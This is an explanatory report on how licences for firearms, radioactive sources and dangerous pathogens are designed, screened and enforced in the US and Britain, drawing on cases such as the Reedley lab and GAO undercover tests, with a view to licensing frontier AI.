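# Licensing dangerous means: how permits for firearms, radioactive materials and pathogens work, and what they suggest for frontier AI

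## What a licence does, and how three licensing regimes arose

Licensing is a way to control dangerous things that some people have good reason to own. The law bans possessing or using the thing, and an authority exempts particular people or organisations that pass a test and accept conditions. Governments license guns, the radioactive materials that hospitals and factories use, and the microbes that cause anthrax and plague in this way. Some legislators and researchers now propose licensing the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the older regimes offer evidence on what that would involve.

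### The parts of a licence

A licence has four parts: a default prohibition, a test for lifting it, conditions the holder must keep meeting, and a power to revoke the permission. The American rules on dangerous pathogens contain all four, although the statute calls the permission a "registration". Under the criminal title of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly possesses a listed pathogen or toxin without a registration faces up to five years in prison. The public health title of the U.S. Code (2010) supplies the other three parts. Applicants must have a lawful purpose. Once registered, they must keep the material secure, give access only to people with a legitimate need to handle it, and promptly report any theft or loss. The health secretary may inspect them, and may deny or revoke the registration.

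A scheme's name is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a licence. Registration in the ordinary sense only requires people to tell the authority who holds what, and gives it no power to refuse. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), which covers American regulation generally, defines a permit by six elements, whatever the form is called: a statute delegates the power, an administrative agency exercises it, the agency has some discretion, courts can review the decision, the outcome is an affirmative grant of permission, and the act would otherwise be unlawful. This definition adds court review to the four-part list, which matters to applicants the agency turns down, but it leaves out continuing conditions and withdrawal. Those matter more for firearms and pathogens than for a building permit, because the danger lasts as long as the possession does.

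### From outright ban to free possession

A licence sits in the middle of a scale. The table runs from the strictest form of control to the loosest.

| Form of control | What a person must do first | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Nothing is enough | Selling lead paint for homes in the United States |
| Specific licence | Apply, and pass an individual review | Driving a car |
| General licence | Meet published terms, with no individual review | Hanging an exit sign lit by tritium, a radioactive gas, in an American shop |
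| Registration | Enter the thing in an official record | Keeping a car on the road |
| Notification | Tell the authority about a plan, then go ahead | Organising a protest march in England |
| Free possession with liability | Nothing, but pay for any harm | Owning a bicycle |

Driving involves both licensing and registration. The licensing office can refuse a bad driver, while the vehicle register mostly records who keeps which car.

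Neighbouring forms of regulation overlap. Federal law sets a minimum of 25 years in prison for possessing variola, the smallpox virus, but the same section of the U.S. Code exempts work under the authority of the health secretary, so an official can still allow it. At the less strict end, Biber and Ruhl describe general permits under which the operator tells the agency what it intends to do and may proceed unless the agency moves to stop it. A general permit that requires no notice is, in practice, an exemption.

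### Two choices in designing a licence

An authority that requires a licence can make it specific or general. A specific licence goes to one applicant after a review, while a general licence covers everyone who meets the set terms. Biber and Ruhl describe the difference as one of defaults. Under a general permit, the activity is lawful until the agency withdraws approval, whereas an activity that needs a specific permit is unlawful until the agency grants approval. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, gives examples of both. The US Army Corps of Engineers has issued general permits that let people fill wetlands in certain circumstances without filing any paperwork. The approval process for the Keystone XL oil pipeline is at the other extreme, where an applicant can submit thousands of pages and wait months for an answer.

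With a general licence, the agency does most of its work in advance. It studies the whole class of activity, usually with public comment, and has little to do once people start using the permit. The rules for specific licences are quicker to set up, but the agency then has to keep deciding individual cases. Biber and Ruhl propose choosing between the two according to how much harm the activity can do and how much that harm varies from case to case. They recommend a general permit where both are low, a specific one where both are high, and something in between for mixed cases. They would lean further towards general permits if, for instance, the fixed costs of applying would shut out small firms or the paperwork would overwhelm the agency.

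A licensing system can be overloaded if too many people or facilities need permits. When American law seemed to require permits for greenhouse gases, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that six million sources might need one, and it tried to defer the requirement for all but the largest. The Regulatory Review article describes the industry's legal challenge as partly a gamble that requiring permits for all of them would break the system.

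Guns, dangerous pathogens and strong radioactive sources are high on both measures, since the harm depends so much on who has them and how carefully they keep them. We would therefore expect governments to require specific licences, and they mostly do. If these items were under a general licence without a notice requirement, the agency would not know whom to inspect. But specific licences favour incumbents. A firm that has obtained one permit finds the next easier to get because it has already gathered the information and learned the process, while a newcomer has to do both from scratch.

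The other choice is how much discretion the authority has to refuse a licence. Under a shall-issue rule, it must license anyone who meets fixed criteria. Under a may-issue rule, it may refuse on its own judgement. The terms come from American disputes over permits to carry concealed handguns. The Supreme Court sharply limited may-issue rules for these permits in 2022. A shall-issue rule can work almost like a may-issue rule in practice if its criteria call for judgement. For example, under the Firearms Act 1968, police in Great Britain "shall" grant a firearm certificate, but only if the chief officer is satisfied that the applicant is fit to be entrusted with a gun, has a good reason to have one and will not endanger the public.

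Under the U.S. Code's pathogen rules, laboratories must deny access to anyone in a fixed set of "restricted" categories, which include fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions. If federal agencies only reasonably suspect someone of, for example, knowing involvement with a terrorist organisation, the health secretary decides whether to limit or deny access.

### Why not a ban, or a lawsuit?

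A ban is easier to police than a licence, because anyone found with the banned item is an offender, but it also rules out every legitimate use. Doctors treat cancer with radioactive sources, farmers shoot pests, and nobody can develop an anthrax vaccine without anthrax. When Congress first regulated dangerous pathogens in 1996, it wrote in its findings (which appear as a note in the U.S. Code) that protecting the public should not stop people with "legitimate objectives" from obtaining the agents for clinical and research purposes.

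Liability is the more serious alternative to licensing, since in the ideal case it needs no regulator. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) makes the argument with a simple model. A person spends *x* on precautions, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society does best when total expected cost, *x + p(x)h*, is as low as possible. If courts make the injurer pay *h* after every accident, that sum is also the injurer's own expected cost, so a self-interested injurer will take the amount of care that is best for society.

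The result depends on the injurer being able to pay. Someone whose assets *w* are smaller than the harm *h* can lose no more than *w*, so they weigh only *x + p(x)w*. If a laboratory worth $10 million could cause $1 billion of harm, a safety measure that lowers the yearly chance of disaster by one in 10,000 is worth $100,000 a year to society but only $1,000 a year to the laboratory. The laboratory will not buy the measure if it costs $50,000 a year. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem and lists safety regulation among the remedies, along with minimum asset requirements and criminal liability.

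*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) is the standard comparison of liability and regulation. It weighs four considerations: whether private parties or the authority know more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might never face a suit, and what each system costs to administer. For dangerous means, the size of the possible harm and the difficulty of tracing a release or theft to its source both favour regulation. Courts can in principle make up for injurers who escape by raising damages. If only one injurer in five ever has to pay, they can charge that one five times the harm. Raising damages does not help when the injurer could not pay for the harm even once.

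Knowledge and cost can favour liability instead. The holder of a hazard may understand it better than any inspector, and liability, unlike a licensing office, costs nothing to administer until somebody gets hurt. Lawsuits are expensive when they do come, however, and Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for each dollar that reaches a victim. Overall, he concludes in the earlier article that significant hazards to health and the environment ought to face direct constraints. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), adds that regulators misjudge risks and liability dilutes incentives, so using both together is generally better than using either alone. A licence therefore makes most sense as an addition to liability.

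Shavell's models deal with accidents. The case for checking people beforehand is stronger for deliberate misuse than these models imply, because no payment repairs a death and the prospect of paying damages will not deter a person who intends to kill.

### How the three regimes arose

The United States at first put few restrictions on possessing pathogens, whereas nuclear materials started as a government monopoly. How freely people can possess firearms still varies by country and weapon.

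Congress passed the Gun Control Act in October 1968, after gunmen had killed Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert Kennedy that spring. Lee Harvey Oswald had shot President Kennedy five years earlier with a rifle he bought by mail order, and the Act stopped most mail-order sales of guns to the public across state lines. It also requires anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in firearms to hold a federal licence, issued by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Department of Justice. Buyers need no federal licence, though the Act bars some people from having guns, including those with serious criminal convictions. A minority of states, including Connecticut and New Jersey, have permit-to-purchase laws, which require a person to obtain a licence before buying a handgun or other firearm.

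Britain and Australia license owners as well as dealers. The British Parliament introduced a police certificate for pistols and rifles in 1920, and under the Firearms Act 1968 the chief officer of the local police force still decides who gets one. Parliament banned most private handguns in 1997, after a man used lawfully held handguns to murder sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane. In Australia, the states and territories run the licensing. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, they agreed within weeks on common rules, the National Firearms Agreement. Every owner needs a licence and a genuine reason to have a gun, and every gun must be registered. The police can refuse someone a licence, and if they later withdraw one, they can use the register to find that person's guns.

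The law on nuclear materials loosened over time. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved the material used in bombs and reactors for the federal government, and its 1954 amendment laid the foundation for a civilian industry, according to slides on the system's history by Andrea Kock, the American regulator's acting head of nuclear materials. At first, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress separated the two tasks in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and made a new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for regulation, according to Landauer, a radiation-monitoring company.

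Most American holders of radioactive materials still answer to their state. Since 1959, section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act has allowed the federal regulator to hand part of its authority to states. The state's governor and the NRC's chairman sign an agreement, which can cover radioisotopes, uranium and thorium, and limited quantities of "special nuclear materials" such as plutonium, according to the NRC's *Agreement State Program*. The commission must first find the state's programme adequate to protect public health and compatible with its own, according to its guidance to states. The state then regulates under its own laws. Kentucky became the first Agreement State in 1962, and there were 39 by March 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States*. In September 2024 the NRC counted 17,279 materials licences, of which 15,265, or 88 per cent, were under Agreement States.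 The NRC still regulates all commercial and research reactors and the nuclear fuel plants, wherever they are, and it licenses federal agencies even inside Agreement States.

The pathogen regime began with a mail order in 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, a well and tank inspector at a food-testing laboratory in Ohio, bought $300 worth of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague. His employer told reporters that he had used its equipment and certification without permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Staff at the supplier, in Rockville, Maryland, became suspicious when he pestered them about the order. They alerted the authorities, who found three vials in the glove compartment of his car, as The Spokesman-Review reported. The courts convicted Harris of fraud for misrepresenting why he wanted the bacteria. There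 was little else to charge him with. According to a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), no licensing, registration or safety requirements then applied to people who transferred pathogens within the United States.

Congress responded with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 15, 1997, anyone who wanted to send or receive a listed "select agent" had to register with the CDC, which could inspect the applicant's premises and charged a fee, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *New Federal Provisions to Regulate Hazardous Substances*. This closed the route Harris had used but left a large gap, because a laboratory that already had anthrax and neither shipped nor received any did not have to register.

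In the autumn of 2001 someone posted four letters containing anthrax. They made 22 people ill and killed five of them, and Congress tightened the law twice within a year, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* recounts. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defined who may not have access to select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended control from transfer to possession and use. It first required everyone who possessed a select agent to notify the health secretary by September 10, 2002, according to the University of South Florida's *Biosafety Program*. New regulations took effect on February 7, 2003, and holders have needed permission ever since. In seven years the United States had gone from almost no control, through notification, to a specific licence.

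Two agencies run the programme. The CDC handles agents that infect people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service handles those that threaten animals or plants. Both regulate agents that endanger people and animals alike. Only 230 organisations were registered in 2024, 84 per cent of them with the CDC, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us*, whereas police forces in England and Wales oversee several hundred thousand certificate holders.

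The proposals for AI attach a licence to a company, a model or a stage of the work, such as a training run or a release. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, often over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. In a release, the company lets outsiders use the model, either through a service it controls or by publishing the model's files for anyone to copy.

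## Deciding what needs a licence and what holders must do

A licensing law has to define what people need permission to have. The American pathogen programme uses a list of names. For radioactive sources, the strictness of the rules depends mainly on a measured quantity, while gun laws describe types of weapon. These methods differ in who can change the definition, how long a change takes and what they leave out.

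### Naming the dangerous organisms

The health and agriculture secretaries each list the organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat in their field, and must review their lists at least every two years. The CDC, which acts for the health secretary, gives its criteria in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024): the agent's effect on health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, how well drugs and vaccines work against it, and anything else the secretary thinks relevant. Since 2018 the agriculture secretary has also had to consider whether the harm to research from listing an agent would outweigh the benefit, according to *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), a proposal by the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service.

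The latest revision took nearly five years. The two agencies asked the public in March 2020 which agents to drop, published proposals on January 30, 2024, and issued final rules that December. The changes, which took effect on January 16, 2025, removed five agents: three species of *Brucella*, African horse sickness virus, and a mildew that attacks maize and sugar cane.

*Brucella*, a group of bacteria that mainly infect livestock, was the easy case for lifting controls. Of the 335 comments the CDC received in 2020, 325 favoured dropping at least one of three species from the controls. Brucellosis rarely kills people or passes between them, antibiotics work against it, and researchers complained that the rules were slowing work on vaccines for wildlife. Even so, laboratories had to follow the controls in 2024, when the three species were still among the agents most often registered with the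 CDC, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

African horse sickness was more contentious. One commenter pointed out that the virus kills many of the horses it infects, that insects that can carry it live in the United States, and that no vaccine is available there. In its final rule, APHIS replied that what matters under the law is whether someone is likely to use a pathogen as a weapon, and what would happen if they did. A virus that spreads only through insects is hard to disseminate, and other countries have vaccines.

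The CDC also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, the group with the greatest risk from misuse, although nine of the ten commenters opposed this. The agency cited a death rate of 40 to 100 per cent and the virus's ability to spread between people. The change probably cost little, because every laboratory registered for Nipah was already registered for another Tier 1 agent.

The CDC dropped two other proposals. It had planned to take the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1 while leaving the toxin in. It still thought the bacteria did not meet the Tier 1 standard, but commenters persuaded it that laboratories would struggle to work out which rules applied at each step of an experiment. It had also planned to replace "monkeypox virus" on the list with "Mpox virus (clade I)", the more dangerous of two variants. It kept the old name because common tests could not tell the variants apart,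 so under the new one a laboratory with an unidentified sample might not have known whether the rules applied.

Additions can be faster than removals. The CDC put laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses on the list in November 2021, and explained its reasons in the final rule, published in March 2023. But the agency still cannot list a danger until somebody identifies it. One commenter argued in 2024 that a list cannot deal with unknown or engineered organisms, and the CDC replied that Congress requires it to keep one. Another wanted controls on the genetic material from which someone could build a listed virus. The CDC said that making such agents synthetically is getting easier, but promised only to review the risk further.

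Toxins are on the list too, but the rules exempt small amounts. A researcher can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. In 2024 the CDC doubled the exempt amount of certain conotoxins, the poisons of cone snails, from 100 to 200 milligrams, after the Department of Homeland Security modelled how much an attacker would need. The limit applies to the total that one researcher controls, so someone has to track each researcher's holdings. Kansas State University's *Support research safety* (2026) asked the university's researchers to check their inventories and report any listed toxin by July 1.

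### Adding up radioactive sources

Nearly every radioactive source in industry or medicine needs some kind of licence, and the rules become stricter as the quantity rises. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks sources in five categories by the injury they could cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains the top three. A Category 1 source would probably kill or permanently injure someone who stayed in contact with it for more than a few minutes. A Category 2 source could do the same over hours to days. A Category 3 source could cause permanent injury over days to weeks but is unlikely to kill anyone.

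The NRC's main security rules, known as Part 37, start at Category 2. The threshold for that category depends on the material. For caesium-137 it is 1 terabecquerel (TBq), or a trillion radioactive decays per second, and for cobalt-60 it is 0.3 TBq. Category 3 begins at a tenth of the Category 2 threshold.

A holder could avoid the stricter rules by keeping many smaller sources, so the NRC uses a sum of fractions. The holder divides the activity *A* of each source by the Category 2 threshold *T* for that material, and adds up the results:

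*S = A₁/T₁ + A₂/T₂ + A₃/T₃ + …*

Part 37 applies when *S* reaches 1. Suppose a company keeps these three sources in one store:

| Source | Activity (TBq) | Category 2 threshold (TBq) | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Cobalt-60 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Americium-241 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

The total is 1.2, so the stricter rules apply, although no single source would trigger them. Using fractions lets the company add up materials that are dangerous in different amounts. The sum includes only sources that an intruder could reach by breaking through a single barrier. If the company locked the americium in a separate store, the totals would be 0.8 and 0.4, and neither store would come under Part 37. The company would avoid the stricter rules at little cost, and a thief who broke into either store would find less to steal.

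The rule works only if someone adds up the sources, because a seller can't see what the buyer has ordered elsewhere. *Nuclear Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how GAO investigators invented a company and obtained a licence for one source just below the Category 2 threshold. They then got sellers to commit to supplying several Category 3 quantities that together reached Category 2.

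Changing these rules requires a majority of the NRC's commissioners. GAO recommended in 2016 that the commission track Category 3 sources and make sellers confirm each buyer's licence with the regulator. In December 2021 the commissioners told their staff to draft new Category 3 rules that would not add these sources to the tracking system. A 2–2 vote blocked the draft in March 2024, and GAO found no change in the commission's position as of March 2026.

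The commission justifies stopping at Category 2 by arguing that basic safety and security rules already cover Category 3 sources, which rarely kill. However, the categories rank sources by how badly they could injure someone nearby. This may understate the harm from a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with explosives, because much of the damage would probably come from evacuating and cleaning up the area.

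### Classifying guns by type

Gun laws mostly classify weapons by design. The US National Firearms Act of 1934 covers machine guns, silencers, explosive devices, and rifles and shotguns with short barrels. For rifles, that means a barrel shorter than 16 inches. Private owners must have these items registered with the ATF, which has to approve each transfer. British law bans machine guns and most handguns. It has separate certificates for rifles and ordinary shotguns, and the shotgun certificate is easier to get.

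Definitions based on physical features, such as barrel length, are easy to check, but manufacturers can design around them. A bump stock is an attachment that uses a rifle's recoil to fire it at close to the speed of a machine gun. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the ATF issued a rule in December 2018 that classed them as machine guns. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in June 2024. The statute defines a machine gun as a gun that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", and the majority found that the trigger of a rifle with a bump stock still has to move for every shot. Only Congress can now widen the federal definition to include bump stocks.

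Legislatures can also move quickly. Parliament passed its first handgun ban in February 1997, eleven months after the Dunblane shooting, much faster than the CDC removed *Brucella* from its list. But Parliament moved that fast only because of a massacre, whereas the CDC has to review its list even when nothing has gone wrong.

Old guns and unassembled guns create further gaps. The Gun Control Act generally does not treat a gun made in or before 1898 as a firearm, even if it still works. Kits for building a gun at home raised the question of when a set of parts becomes a firearm. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule covering some kits, which the Supreme Court upheld in March 2025. The statute already covered weapons that a person could readily convert to fire, so the agency had more room to interpret it than it had with bump stocks.

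### What a holder agrees to

Holders of pathogens and radioactive sources have broadly similar duties. They must keep the material secure, report thefts and losses, train the staff who handle it, keep records, and transfer it only to someone authorised to have it. A named person is answerable for all this, either a radiation safety officer (for radioactive materials) or a "responsible official" (in a pathogen laboratory). In January 2024 APHIS proposed stating explicitly that nobody may be the responsible official at more than one registered organisation, because the job requires someone who knows what is happening on site.

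Gun owners have fewer duties, particularly in the United States. A British certificate holder must keep guns where unauthorised people cannot reach them, as far as is reasonably practicable, and report any theft or loss to the police. American federal law imposes no general duty on private owners of ordinary guns to store them securely or report a theft or loss, though some states do. Licensed dealers must report a theft or loss within 48 hours.

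In 2024 registered laboratories sent the Federal Select Agent Program 273 reports of possible releases, none of which led to illness or spread outside the laboratory. They also reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory found its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight reports to record-keeping errors. These figures depend on honest reporting, but they suggest that record-keeping errors are much more common than actual losses of material.

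The duties rise with the danger. The table compares the basic rules with those for the most dangerous pathogens and sources.

| Duty | Other select agents | Tier 1 agents | Category 3 sources | Category 1 and 2 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | FBI security risk assessment | Also the laboratory's own suitability check, with monitoring afterwards | Suitable training and experience | Also fingerprints and a background check for unescorted access |
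| Physical security | Written plan and restricted access | Also three barriers and an intrusion alarm | Protection against unauthorised removal | Also a system to detect, assess and respond to intruders |
| Planning for trouble | Incident response plan and yearly drills | Also an occupational health programme | Procedures for reporting incidents and losses | Also a response plan with local police |
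| Transfers | Agency approves each one in advance | Same | Seller checks the buyer's licence, and a paper copy is enough | Seller verifies the licence through the regulator |

Tiers save money only if few holders need the top one. Among pathogen laboratories, 52 per cent were registered for Tier 1 agents in 2024, so the strictest duties applied to most of them. Tiers also give applicants an incentive to stay just below the threshold for a stricter tier. GAO's fictitious company applied for a source slightly under the Category 2 threshold because the regulator reviewed an applicant's specific security measures before issuing a licence for Category 1 or 2, but not for Category 3.

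### Following items from hand to hand

A regulator may know who first obtained a dangerous item and still lose track of it when it is resold. The NRC tracks each Category 1 and 2 radioactive source from manufacture to disposal in a database called the National Source Tracking System. A holder that makes, sends, receives or disposes of one of these sources must report it by the end of the next business day. Each January, the holder also checks its inventory against the database. According to the NRC, there are about 11,000 transfers of these sources a year.

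Category 3 sources are not in the database, even when the sum of fractions brings them under Part 37. The company with three sources at 0.4 of the threshold must follow Part 37, but the database only includes sources that are large enough individually, and each of the three is too small. The NRC acknowledged that the database would not have detected GAO investigators' attempts to buy Category 3 sources in 2022. The government could therefore require strict security for a collection of sources without any national record of where the individual sources came from.

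The pathogen programme requires approval before a transfer. The sender and recipient complete a request to transfer, one of five standard forms described by the CDC (2020). The CDC or APHIS approves the request only if the recipient is allowed to hold that agent. The approval lasts 30 days, and the recipient must confirm delivery within two business days. If the package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must tell the agency immediately.

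This gives the government a record of each authorised shipment, but it cannot measure how much of an organism exists, because bacteria and viruses multiply. Someone could take a trace from a vial and grow a new culture without changing the number of vials. A serial number is much more informative for a caesium source, which does not multiply.

The records also omit material that organisations do not know they have. Since 2003 the programme has received at least 100 reports from organisations that "discovered" select agents they were not registered to hold, according to APHIS's January 2024 proposal. Many had belonged to researchers who left without handing over their samples. Others had obsolete names on their labels, or had sat in laboratories that stopped working on them decades before the rules began.

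APHIS and the CDC wanted the regulations to require immediate reports of such finds, and planned a separate form for them. Laboratories had been reporting them on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which made the finds harder to study. The agencies split the January 2024 proposal in two and left this part out of the final rules that December, along with other biosafety and security provisions. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) described those provisions as still under deliberation. The CDC sought comments on the new form again in September 2026, with a deadline of November 9, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws.

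When an American dealer sells an ordinary gun, the dealer holds the main record, which consists of a federal form filled in by the buyer and an entry in the dealer's logbook. When police recover a gun from a crime, the ATF asks the manufacturer which wholesaler or dealer received it, then follows the sales to the first retail buyer. The ATF has no central list to search because Congress barred it in 1986 from using dealers' records to create a registry of ordinary guns and their owners. The trail often ends at the first buyer because federal law does not require private owners to keep a record when they resell a gun, although some states require private sales to go through a dealer.

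### The laboratory in Reedley

Each of these systems starts with a holder or seller known to the authorities. A warehouse in Reedley, a California town of about 25,000 people, shows what happens when they don't know. Its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, sold medical test kits. A customer sued his company in 2022, and a court ordered an inspection of its premises in nearby Fresno. Inspectors found refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. Prosecutors said that Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name.

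In December 2022 a city code enforcement officer, Jesalyn Harper, noticed a bad smell and a garden hose sticking out of the supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found about 1,000 mice and vials with labels such as "Malaria" and "HIV", according to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026). County officials obtained a warrant in April 2023. Inspecting and clearing the building took 76 days and involved 14 agencies, according to KVPR's *Few cities join Fresno County ordinance to regulate biolabs* (2026), and the city spent more than $310,000 destroying the contents.

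It is unclear whether Zhu needed a select-agent registration. The CDC identified at least 20 potential infectious agents, including the viruses that cause dengue, hepatitis B and rubella. Those three are not on the select-agent list, so a private laboratory can possess them without registering. Ebola is on the list, and one refrigerator was labelled "Ebola", but nobody tested the vials. The FBI later found that the pathogens could no longer be identified and posed no threat to the community, according to World Journal's *非製造生化武器 加州恐怖實驗室中國負責人被定這罪*, a Chinese-language report.

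Reedley therefore exposed two gaps. A laboratory can keep harmful organisms that are not dangerous enough for the list, and the programme has no routine way to find a laboratory that ought to register but does not. The first gap is partly deliberate, because listing every common pathogen would burden thousands of ordinary laboratories. The second is harder to defend, and stricter duties for registered laboratories would not close it. In January 2026 police found laboratory equipment and more than 1,000 samples of unknown liquid in the garage of a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu. That discovery also came from an outsider, through a tip from someone who had worked at the house. Zhu's lawyer denied that his client was involved in any laboratory there.

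A jury convicted Zhu in May 2026 of selling $3.8 million in fraudulent COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration about his identity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge him with running an illegal laboratory. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that he was still awaiting sentence in late October, though its headline misstates what he was convicted of.

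The select-agent rules apply to anyone who holds a listed organism, and other laws cover laboratories that test patients, so KVPR goes too far in stating that neither the state nor the federal government regulates private laboratories. But no general licensing requirement existed that would have put Zhu's warehouse on an inspector's list. Fresno County has since written its own ordinance to regulate private laboratories, though only five of its 15 cities had joined by February 2026.

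## Screening applicants and verifying their licences

Screening covers only people who apply for a licence, so it did not cover the operators of the warehouse in Reedley. The checks range from a computer search that takes minutes to interviews, references and a home visit. Sellers then need to confirm that a buyer's licence is genuine. In three rounds of undercover tests, sellers of radioactive material failed to do this more often than regulators failed to spot a fake company.

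### Laboratory staff

Anyone who wants access to select agents must pass a security risk assessment by the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. The assessment is an electronic search of records to check whether the USA PATRIOT Act bars the person from access. The Act bars, among others, unlawful drug users, people who are in the country illegally, and people convicted of or charged with a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The FBI also checks the organisation, unless it is a government body. An approval lasts three years.

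The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 8,902 people held an approval at the end of 2024. It granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Of those 18, seven were in the country illegally, six had convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment, and one had a disqualifying official finding of mental illness or incapacity. No one was refused for links to terrorism. Four people appealed, and all lost.

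The refusal rate was roughly 0.4 per cent. This figure is approximate because the programme reports approvals rather than the number of people assessed, and it counts someone who works at two laboratories twice. Between 2015 and 2023 the programme refused 10 to 30 people a year, so 2024 was typical.

Approving a new laboratory can take years. In 2024 the programme handled 15 applications from new organisations, of which only three had arrived that year and two dated from 2019. It approved seven, including one from 2019, and two applicants withdrew. Inspectors review the applicant's rooms and documents before the programme decides. Applicants may cause some of the delay themselves, since a laboratory that fails to meet the standards has to fix its premises or paperwork before it can be approved.

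Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must also assess each person's suitability themselves, both before giving them access and afterwards. They need a procedure for staff to report worrying behaviour, including their own. The FBI's search can reveal a conviction, but it will not reveal that a researcher has started threatening colleagues, which people working nearby might notice.

### Firms with radioactive sources

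A company that wants a radioactive source applies to the NRC or, in most of the country, to its state. At the NRC, a licensing assistant first checks that the application is complete. A licence reviewer then decides whether it contains enough information to assess. The NRC expects to finish both steps within 30 days of receiving the application, and the full technical review follows. The reviewer also completes a checklist to assess whether the company will use the material as it claims, and looks up whether the NRC has banned any of the company's staff from licensed work.

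Since 2019, an official has also had to visit any applicant the regulator does not already know. This requirement grew out of the undercover tests.

The government leaves the vetting of individual staff to the company. Part 37, the security rules for Category 1 and 2 sources, requires each licence holder to appoint a "reviewing official" who decides which employees may be alone with the material. The eCFR's *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (2013), part of the online edition of federal regulations, sets out the investigation. It covers the previous seven years, or the time since the person turned 18 if that is shorter. The company must:

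- take fingerprints, which the NRC passes to the FBI for a search of criminal records
- confirm the person's identity and education
- contact every employer from those seven years
- speak to referees who are not close family, and look for some whom the applicant did not suggest

The rules also protect applicants. Before refusing an applicant, the company must let them correct or explain what it has found. It cannot refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in an acquittal, or an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome.

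Every ten years the company must recheck each approved person, but only by taking fingerprints and searching criminal records. In April 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish this recheck. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) states that no recheck has led a company to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement took effect in 2013. It adds that a company can withdraw access whenever it learns something troubling. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on March 31, 2027, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that promotes nuclear energy.

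The NRC's evidence supports dropping this recheck more strongly than it supports dropping rechecks in general. A search of criminal records would miss debts, threats or a new allegiance, so it may have found no one because it covers so little. The NRC could have proposed asking employers and referees again instead.

### Gun buyers

American gun shops run the quickest check in the three regimes. The buyer fills in a form, and the dealer contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System or a state agency that searches the same records. The search covers convictions, certain court orders and other legal bars, and the answer usually comes within minutes. Nobody has to interview the buyer or ask why they want the gun. Federal law does not require this search when a private owner sells a gun to someone in the same state, though some states do require it.

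If the FBI has not decided after three business days, the dealer can generally complete the sale. Dylann Roof bought a pistol this way in April 2015. He had admitted possessing drugs, which the FBI's director later said should have blocked the sale, but the examiner had not found the record in time. In June, Roof killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

States with permit-to-purchase laws also screen buyers before they go to a gun shop. In New Jersey, someone who wants a handgun applies to the police, gives fingerprints, names two references and consents to a search of mental health records. The statute gives the police 30 days to decide.

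British police check applicants more thoroughly. An applicant for a firearm certificate needs two referees, and the police obtain medical information from the applicant's doctor. An officer usually visits the applicant's home to ask questions and see where the guns will be kept. The process can take months. The table compares the four approaches.

| Permission | Who decides | What they examine | When they look again |
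|---|---|---|---|
| Access to select agents | The federal programme, after an FBI search | Records, against fixed legal bars | Every three years |
| Unescorted access to Category 1 or 2 sources | The company that holds the licence | Seven years of history, criminal records, employers and referees | Every ten years, criminal records only |
| Buying a gun from an American dealer | The FBI or a state agency | Records, against fixed legal bars | At the next purchase from a dealer |
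| British firearm certificate | The local police | Records, referees, medical information, interview and home | Every five years |

The personal checks can reveal things that aren't in any database, but they cost far more per applicant and depend on the officer asking good questions and taking the answers seriously.

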